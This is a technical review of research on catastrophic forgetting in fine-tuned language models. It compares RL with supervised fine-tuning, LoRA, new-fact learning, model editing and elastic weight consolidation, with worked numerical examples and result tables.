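*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that forgetting depends on how far the child's answers on the new task have moved from the parent's. A new task usually has many good solutions, and the paper argues that RL tends to find one close to the parent. If this is right, developers can estimate forgetting from the new task, without testing the old abilities.

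### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL, using varied settings. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six older abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on the older abilities hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with large losses in the older abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop in those scores.

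They saw the same pattern in OpenVLA, a seven-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot. They taught it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a later study of similar robot models, found that RL on a series of tasks caused little forgetting, but replacing RL with SFT caused a lot.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 6. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

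Whatever the training method, the loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against KL(parent‖child), averaged over the digit images. This curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(child‖parent), the order used in the usual RL penalty, explained 93%, and various measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. The weak result for weight changes fits the two-weight model, in which the larger change was the harmless one.

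In the language models, KL(parent‖child) explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They also say they don't know why a shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

They tested the idea more directly by working out which digit labels would keep the small network as close as possible to its parent while making every answer correct. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained child did about as well as RL. At least in this network, forgetting depended more on which correct answers were used for training than on the training algorithm.

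### Keeping the parent's preferences among right answers

Suppose a parent answers a question with right answer A 50% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. A child can become perfect by dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest, which gives A a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and B a probability of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, 1/0.6, so

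KL(child‖parent) = ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51

No other child that is always right is closer to the parent by this measure. If SFT instead teaches the child to imitate a teacher that always writes B, the child is also always right, but its divergence from the parent is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, 4.5 times that of the first child. If the teacher always writes A, the divergence is only ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69.

RL tends to find solutions close to the parent because it learns from answers the model already gives. If the parent gives right answer A five times as often as right answer B, rewarding both largely preserves its preference for A. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL ends at the perfect child with the lowest KL(child‖parent). The proof assumes that each update fits the rewarded answers almost exactly. It also assumes that the possible models form a mathematically convenient family, which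 is not generally true of neural networks.

Real RL may therefore not end at the nearest solution. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified model of RL in which training without a KL penalty concentrates on whichever valid strategy the parent already preferred. In the example, that would be answer A alone, at 0.69, which is farther from the parent than the nearest solution but still much closer than B.

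The theorem also doesn't match the experiments, because it minimises KL(child‖parent), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(parent‖child). By the second measure, every perfect child is infinitely far from the parent, because it gives zero probability to wrong answers that the parent gave 40% of the time. Real children always leave some probability on wrong answers. If the rescaled child leaves 1% on them, KL(parent‖child) is about 1.18. For a child that gives B 98%, A 1% and wrong answers 1%, it is about 3.20. The rescaled child is closer to the parent by both measures in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the second measure.

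Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and usually makes wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own right answers kept old abilities about as well as full RL, while training on both right and wrong answers from outside the model did about as badly as SFT. This suggests that RL keeps old abilities better because it uses the model's own answers.

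### Old and new modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also credit training on the model's own outputs but explain the benefit differently. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

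| Parent and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tests | RL: gain | RL: loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
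| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These RL runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues point out that theory seems to predict the opposite result. SFT minimises KL(target‖child), which becomes very large if the child gives almost no probability to an output the target might produce, so the child should spread its probability widely. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(child‖target), which lets the child concentrate its probability on part of the target distribution, so RL seems more likely to lose old behaviour.

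They resolve this with a simulation in which behaviours are points on a line. The target distribution has two peaks, or modes, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The theory's prediction holds if the model has a single mode, which starts on the old knowledge. When the model's overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective.

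The result reverses if the model starts with two modes, one on the old knowledge and a spare one elsewhere. The RL objective moved the spare mode to the new task and left the old one largely intact. For the same gain, the SFT objective took probability from the old mode and reduced the overlap by 0.12. With SFT at a lower learning rate, the model kept the old mode but did not learn the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-mode case because it already has many behaviours.

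*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why SFT drains the old mode in a similar model. Let β be the old mode's share of the probability. SFT on new data alone changes the log-odds of β at the rate

average probability that a new example came from the old mode − β

If β is 0.75 and the modes hardly overlap, the first term might be 0.01, giving a rate of −0.74. The rate stays negative until β is nearly zero, because the new data contain no evidence for the old behaviour. The comparison is uneven because the paper's version of RL includes the old mode in its target, and SFT would also preserve that mode if its data included old examples.

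RL's protection was limited in the simulation too. When Chen and colleagues placed the new task further from the spare mode, RL also began to cause forgetting. RL may therefore protect a parent less when the new task is very unlike what the parent already does.

### Why the parent's own answers can still cause forgetting

Training on a single batch of the parent's own answers didn't prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues had each parent write five answers per question, kept the right ones and used them for SFT. In the earlier example, this would mean training on A and B in a ratio of 5 to 1, the same ratio the nearest perfect child would produce. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on the larger model's answers and only 0.3 after RL.

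The child trained on the parent's answers ended up far from the parent, with a KL(parent‖child) of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for the RL child. A solution near the parent would have fit those answers, but training moved the child farther away. This may explain why the result above seems to contradict the digit experiment, where SFT on the nearest correct labels worked better than RL.

A likely reason is that SFT keeps raising the probability of the exact wording of a fixed set of answers, even after the model has learned to answer correctly. This effect weakens when the model trains on answers it has just written. If all of those answers are right, the pushes towards different wordings cancel out on average. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data made forgetting mild or removed it, while the models learned the new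 task about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better. Generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step, as RL does.

### When KL divergence is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues also checked the KL account in two of their smaller models. Within each task, the RL child always had the lowest KL(parent‖child) and the least forgetting. But across all models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In four of six comparisons between SFT on the parent's answers and SFT on the larger model's answers, the child with the lower KL forgot more.

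KL divergence is even harder to compare across tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B, RL on arithmetic produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on general knowledge produced a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points. One possible reason is that tasks with longer answers give higher values. KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well in these experiments, but it is unreliable for ranking SFT runs or tasks.

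In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after SFT or RL on chemistry questions. They identified each model's circuit, a set of attention heads (the separate units of the attention parts) that together produce the answer. The parent's circuit contained 297 of the 576 heads. The SFT child's circuit included 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL child's included about 68%. The RL child also kept more of its old abilities, although its output had a higher KL divergence from the parent's. They conclude that KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. RL learned the chemistry task more slowly than SFT.

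This evidence against the KL account is weaker than it first appears. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the tests of old abilities. They also ran RL on top of the SFT child, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

The circuit result is suggestive at best. The circuits were for chemistry questions, not for the abilities at risk. Chance also accounts for much of the overlap. The SFT child's circuit had about 265 heads, and a random selection of that size would include 46% of the parent's, compared with 51% for the RL child's 296 heads. The actual overlap was barely above chance for SFT and clearly above it for RL. Repeating the search on an unchanged parent would show how much of the difference comes from the search method.

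Shenfeld and colleagues offer separate evidence that RL preserves a model's internal organisation. They compared how parent and child represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means both models have the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs. The RL child scored 0.94, and an SFT child with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

RL can still cause forgetting. Cheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. To explain this, they describe answering as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL strengthens the strategies that earn rewards in mathematics, and the model comes to prefer them on similar prompts too. It may stop choosing a strategy that another task needs if the mathematics problems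 never reward it. In a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Such a change could do little harm on the new task and a lot elsewhere, so a small distance on the new task doesn't rule out harm to other abilities. The same experiment also shows that the choice of teacher matters in SFT. When both models learned from solutions written by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on every kind of test outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the teacher's habits were closer to Qwen's. They also used a learning rate for SFT that was 50 times the one for RL, so the learning rate, rather than the method, may explain why SFT caused more forgetting in this experiment.

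### Is supervised training itself to blame?

SFT can make a model worse at old questions even when every training answer is right. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier that has several wordings for each of two meanings. Suppose each meaning has two wordings, and on an old question those of the right meaning both score 1.0 and those of the wrong meaning both score 0.5. In a new task, the second meaning is the right one, and the teacher strongly prefers one of its wordings. SFT on this task might also raise that wording's score on the old question from 0.5 to 1.3 and lower its synonym's to −0.3. The meaning's average score is still 0.5, but its preferred wording now beats the right answer's 1.0.

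RL doesn't cause this shift in the classifier, because it rewards both wordings equally. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings, that RL uses exact gradients instead of a few sampled answers, and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The proof therefore shows one way SFT can cause forgetting, but it can't show how much this matters in a language model.

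Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL among released models. Their comparison is less controlled than an experiment that uses the same parent and questions for both methods, but developers' SFT models may also be better tuned than those in experiments.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested how much the training settings matter. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, lowering the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points and preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. They also revisited Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B learning general knowledge, and found SFT settings that matched RL's gain on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

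Chen and colleagues had found that the model learned less at a lower learning rate, even with five times as many passes through the data, but they were using SFT on the parent's own answers. Joshi and colleagues may also have benefited from smaller batches, which allow more steps in the same number of passes.

Joshi and colleagues also tested a method in which the child writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen the teacher's answer guides it token by token. This method worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, but the child could still forget heavily for a very small extra gain. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding it.

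This is a serious problem for the view that SFT causes forgetting because its answers come from outside the parent model. It is a smaller problem for the KL account, because carefully tuned SFT may also keep the child close to its parent.

### Does LoRA protect the parent?

LoRA restricts how the weights can change, rather than which answers the model trains on. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on three tests of older abilities. The LoRA model, at the high rank of 256, solved fewer programming problems (22.4%) but averaged higher on the older abilities (61.7%).

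In mathematics, LoRA offered much less protection. After continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, the two methods scored almost the same on the older abilities (61.3% and 61.6%), but full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on mathematics problems and LoRA only 20.3%. Biderman and colleagues note that these pages contained a lot of ordinary English, which may explain why even full fine-tuning caused little forgetting.

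LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning only partly because it learns less. When trained on programming questions with answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming and forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less when both methods fitted the new data equally well. A higher rank generally lets LoRA learn more but also makes it forget more.

Marek and colleagues, however, found a case in which LoRA learned less and forgot more. The two experiments differ in several ways:

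| | Biderman and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Their own model, 205 million weights |
| New data | 73 million to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics | 10 million tokens of mathematics |
| Learning rate | Tuned separately for each method | 0.00001 for every method |
| Measure of forgetting | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Loss on pretraining text |

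The learning rate is probably an important difference. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA very sensitive to it, so a rate that works for full fine-tuning may work badly for LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that at high rates LoRA even forgot more than full fine-tuning, and added to the weight tables many strong directions unlike any of the parent's. This doesn't directly explain the result of Marek and colleagues, who chose a low rate to limit forgetting.

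The choice of measure may also matter, since loss can rise while benchmark answers stay the same. Rank may matter too, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) suggests that a very low rank can increase the damage because the new task has to fit into too few directions. A good first test would be to repeat the small-model experiment with a separately tuned learning rate for LoRA.

LoRA limits the number of directions in which each weight table can change, but not how far it moves along them. In Palit and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2 1B, removing one direction from each weight change restored most of the lost recall, and even a rank-1 LoRA update can contain one harmful direction. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), standard LoRA training caused so much forgetting that a model with 14 billion weights ended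 up worse than one with 1.5 billion.

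## Adding new facts and overwriting old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts can mean three different things. Suppose a company trains a model on facts about its own business. If the parent model has never seen the company's new product in training, fine-tuning has to create an association. If the parent still names the previous director, fine-tuning has to reverse a large margin in favour of the old answer. If the parent gives the right city for the headquarters, but only for some phrasings of the question, fine-tuning only has to strengthen an existing association.

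### Sorting facts by how well the parent knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled at random from its predictions. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

- Highly known: the top answer was right for every prompt (24% of facts).
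- Maybe known: the top answer was right for some prompts (23%).
- Weakly known: the top answer was never right, but a sampled one sometimes was (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was ever right (36%).

They fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions at a time and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

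accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score 36.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered scores on kinds of questions absent from the training data, though by less.

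These scores are low because the test included facts the parent never knew, so the effect on highly known facts is easier to interpret. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known ones was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. After equally long training on highly known facts, it was 98.4%.

Facts that the parent knew unreliably ("maybe-known" facts) were the most useful to train on. Training on them gave 69.9% accuracy on maybe-known facts that were not in the training data, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts, and barely reduced accuracy elsewhere.

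### Old facts can fail before new ones arrive

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tracked its learning from the start. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its performance then plateaued for a period roughly proportional to the number of people before it learned facts about individuals. During the plateau, it formed the attention patterns that connect a name to an answer. A new model given these patterns from a trained one skipped the plateau.

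As soon as the model could recall facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. If there are 100 equally common birthplaces, a model with no information about someone should give each a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A model that puts most of its probability on a wrong city might give the right one 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Fine-tuning on new people therefore starts by correcting confident mistakes. In the experiment, performance on the original people collapsed within about a hundred steps, long before the model had learned much about the new ones. The common shift that Palit and colleagues described would produce this early collapse. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented the collapse.

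Fine-tuning on people the model had already partly learned about caused no such collapse. Zucchet and colleagues pretrained another model on 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely. It answered about half of the questions about the rare group correctly. Fine-tuning on that group raised this to nearly 70% without a fast drop elsewhere. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' result for maybe-known facts.

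The two studies differ on timing. In PaLM, the damage came late, as the model learned the unknown facts. Known facts in the training mixture probably delayed it, but they can't fully explain the delay, because PaLM also kept most of its highly known facts early in training on unknown facts alone. A large model's facts may have wider margins than those of a small model trained only on biographies.

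### Three explanations for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a model trained on answers it can't know learns to answer without relying on its knowledge. Consistent with this, the later drop disappeared when they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", although the model then declined to answer over 40% of test questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared this explanation with two others: limited capacity and interference between similar facts.

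They first confirmed the original finding in smaller, open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Two intermediate versions replaced one or two tokens of a realistic name with identifier fragments. The table shows the results for 10,000 places of each kind, with similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning.

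| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the model lost 39 points when it was trained on realistic names and at most 4 when it was trained on random identifiers, though it learned all the new facts in both cases.

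Limited storage capacity can't explain this. Choosing among about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need under 8 million bits, and at 2–4 bits per weight the model can hold at least 3 billion bits. A learned habit of guessing is harder to rule out. A model could learn to guess when it sees an identifier and still answer carefully about anything with an ordinary name, so the habit would spread only if the model learned it from realistic names.

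Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with the overlap rule from the addition network, applied to the keys of new and old facts. The pushes from many new facts partly cancel, so the disturbance to an old fact grows with the square root of

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

An old fact is more likely to fail if S or the learning rate is high, and less likely if its margin is wide. The rule ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it does worse when the number of facts changes too. If we use the similarities in the table as the overlap, S is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names, yet the identifiers did less damage. Raw similarity probably includes features that all text shares, so the overlap that matters for identifiers must be much smaller than their raw similarity of 0.45.

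The number of new facts is also a poor guide to how much existing knowledge is damaged. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama 3.1 8B between one and 3,000 unknown facts and counted how many other facts changed category. Training on 10 new facts moved more of these other facts into a worse category than training on 50 did. The learning rate was high, at 0.001, so a few training steps could do a lot of harm.

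Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught a model the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of invented people. A few unknown facts of one kind did serious damage if the model saw no known facts of that kind alongside them, but much less if it saw some. The damage also spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. When a reasoning task contained unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on one with the same meaning in different words.

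Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues found attention almost unchanged and blamed the feed-forward parts, and they reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention. Dang and colleagues' own intervention also complicates their explanation, because penalising changes to the attention parts' output improved accuracy on questions drawn from Wikipedia even though attention to the names in those questions fell further. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward parts caused as much forgetting as training everything, while training only the attention parts caused little forgetting but taught almost none of the new facts. Changes to the feed-forward weights are therefore enough to cause the damage. Attention may still shift as a result, because the feed-forward parts supply much of its input.

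### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another, to test whether a model can keep learning this way. They trained a new LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. Most of the facts contradicted what the model knew about the world. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The metal is new to the model, but the claim conflicts with how metals behave, so a single fact can both add to what the model knows and contradict it.

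The questions tested whether the model could state each fact, apply it and combine it with other knowledge. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen (it couldn't, because the cold would melt it). Strict scoring required the conclusion, while lenient scoring also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. Some runs trained the model on a single statement repeated in two formats, and others used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. After training on one fact, the model was more likely to state the fact without reaching the conclusion if it had seen only repeated statements. Lenient scores then exceeded strict ones by 26–28 points, compared with 3–4 points after training on varied examples.

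O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation. The teacher was a copy of the current model with the fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the fact. The table gives strict accuracy on the first 19 facts after the model had learned the twentieth.

| Training method | Earlier facts: correct answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
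| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers, KL(teacher‖student) | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers, KL(student‖teacher) | 31% |
| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

On a second set of facts, the results were 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples. Training on the student's own answers preserved more than training on the teacher's, as the comparisons of RL with SFT would suggest, but SFT on varied examples did better than either.

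How well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, not on how it had learned that fact. O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. When the ten later facts came as repeated statements, strict accuracy on the first fact was 9.0% if the model had learned it from repeated statements and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%.

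Repetition may teach a model to produce the newest statement regardless of the question. In the runs with repeated statements, 69% of the wrong answers about facts the model failed completely contained material from a later fact. But repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference.

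They also tried to keep successive LoRA updates orthogonal. Strict accuracy on applying and combining earlier facts was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it. This is a weak test of interference between updates, because the updates' measured overlap was already below 1% without the constraint. Even with the best method, which taught facts through varied examples, the average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts.

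### Editing one fact in the weights

Model editing changes chosen facts by calculating new weights directly. If a feed-forward table W returns the value Wk for a subject's key k, the simplest edit that makes it return a new value v* is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v*. For any other key j, the output shifts by (v* − Wk) × (k·j)/(k·k), so outputs for keys orthogonal to k don't change. Practical methods refine this update to protect other facts, and some spread it over several layers. The edit that made the model place the Space Needle in Paris was of this general type.

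Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tried to recover the answers from before such edits without changing the weights again, using three models and five editing methods. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the question, that favoured the original answer over the edited one. When they used the same prefix on 1,000 other edited facts, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model for 80.07% of the facts on average. They also searched for 16 ordinary tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, and these recovered 49.0%.

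The table averages results over the five editing methods. The last two columns show the unedited models' share of correct answers.

| Model | Recovered by vectors | Recovered by text | Unedited, no prefix | Unedited, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 78% | 52% | 22% | 35% |
| GPT-J | 79% | 48% | 33% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 46% | 53% | 73% |

### Was the old fact still there?

Baser and colleagues trained the prefix on different facts from the ones they tested, so it can't have contained the answers. The edited weights must therefore have supplied most of the information, unless the prefix just helped the model guess. The model could plausibly guess when a question has few likely answers, such as a footballer's position. The prefix also raised recall in the unedited models, from 36% to 55% on average, so part of its effect is unrelated to undoing edits. It may make models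 answer more directly or draw out facts that ordinary prompts miss. The recovery rate also counts agreement with the unedited model, even when that model was wrong.

Measurements inside the models suggest that the prefix bypasses the edit. In models edited with a method called MEMIT, the prefix reduced the edit's contribution to the edited layers' output by 64–87%. When the edited and unedited models both received the prefix, their final internal states were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with 0.66–0.80 without it. But the edit's contribution shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so bypassing the edit isn't enough to recover an answer.

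An edit can overwrite a fact for one key and still leave it in the model. Suppose a table has two weights, W = (2, 2), and its output is the dot product of W and a key, with positive meaning Seattle and negative meaning Paris. The usual key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), which gives 2, or Seattle. Editing the output for that key to −2 changes W to (−2, 2), so the usual question now gives Paris. If a prefix turns the key into (0, 1), the output is 2 and the model answers Seattle again. The prefix can steer the model to Seattle only because the second weight still stores that answer. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one working set of layers, which makes such a second route plausible in real models.

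The recovery results are therefore good evidence that many edits leave usable traces of the old fact, but not that each fact survived intact. A stronger test would teach invented facts to one of two matched models, apply the same edits to both, and train a prefix for each. Any recovery in the model that never learned the facts would measure guessing. The results also don't apply directly to fine-tuning, because an edit makes a calculated change to a few layers, while long fine-tuning can change every layer and so damage the alternative routes.

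## Consolidation and the protection of old knowledge

The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for preserving old knowledge, so what a child model keeps depends on how the new data happen to overlap with the old. Consolidation means making new knowledge durable while protecting what a network already stores. Researchers use the word in two senses, which lead to different methods.

One sense of consolidation comes from a theory of human memory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995, partly in response to the sudden forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly and holds general knowledge. The hippocampus then replays the experience many times, mixed with older ones, so the neocortex gradually learns it. Mixing helps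 for the same reason it helped the addition network, which learned all its sums when they came in random order.

The other sense of consolidation concerns individual connections. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) cite experiments showing that when a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and the small outgrowths that carry them swell. The outgrowths stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things, and if researchers selectively erase those outgrowths, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this synaptic consolidation to distinguish it from system-level consolidation, which works by replay.

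### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues built on this idea, ties each weight to its old value with a spring. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Training minimises

new loss + ½λ × the sum, over all weights, of F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

where θ*_i is the parent's value for weight i, F_i is the importance of that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts.

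Suppose the parent's weights are (1,1), with importances 10 and 0.1, and λ is 1. The new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero when the weights add up to 4. It pulls equally on both weights, and each spring has to balance that pull:

10(w₁ − 1) = 0.1(w₂ − 1) = 4 − w₁ − w₂

The second weight therefore moves 100 times as far as the first (1.80 versus 0.018). The table compares this result with ordinary fine-tuning and with springs of equal stiffness, assuming the two importances describe the old loss exactly.

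| Training | Final weights | New loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (2, 2) | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs (5.05 each) | (1.28, 1.28) | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| EWC | (1.02, 2.80) | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. The log probability of a set of weights, given both the old and the new data, is

ln p(new data | θ) + ln p(θ | old data) + a constant

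The second term contains everything the network learned from the old data. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the parent's weights, narrow for important weights and wide for the rest. The importance F_i is an entry of the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i. Near a minimum of the old loss, F_i equals the curvature of that loss, so EWC puts a stronger penalty on changing a weight if moving it would quickly raise the old loss.

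Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot earlier arrangements. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first arrangement better but stopped the network from learning the second properly, as in the table. With EWC, it learned both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to 1 for human-level play. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper that reuses the original title, and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed new learning.

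EWC treats each weight separately, so it can penalize a harmless change more than a harmful one. In the two-weight model that outputs 2 for the input (1,1), both weights have an importance of 1. Moving the weights from (1,1) to (2,0) leaves the output unchanged but incurs a penalty of 1, while moving them to (0,1) changes the output to 1 and incurs a penalty of only ½. EWC can't account for the way the two changes in the first move cancel out.

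The importances can also be too low for facts the model knows well. In the toy model that chooses between London and Dublin, the importance of the single weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of London. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. If fine-tuning moved the weight from 4.6 (p = 0.99) to 0 (p = 0.5), the loss on London would rise by 0.68, but the penalty would be only 0.10. Like the other approximations based on slopes and curvature, EWC is reliable only for small moves.

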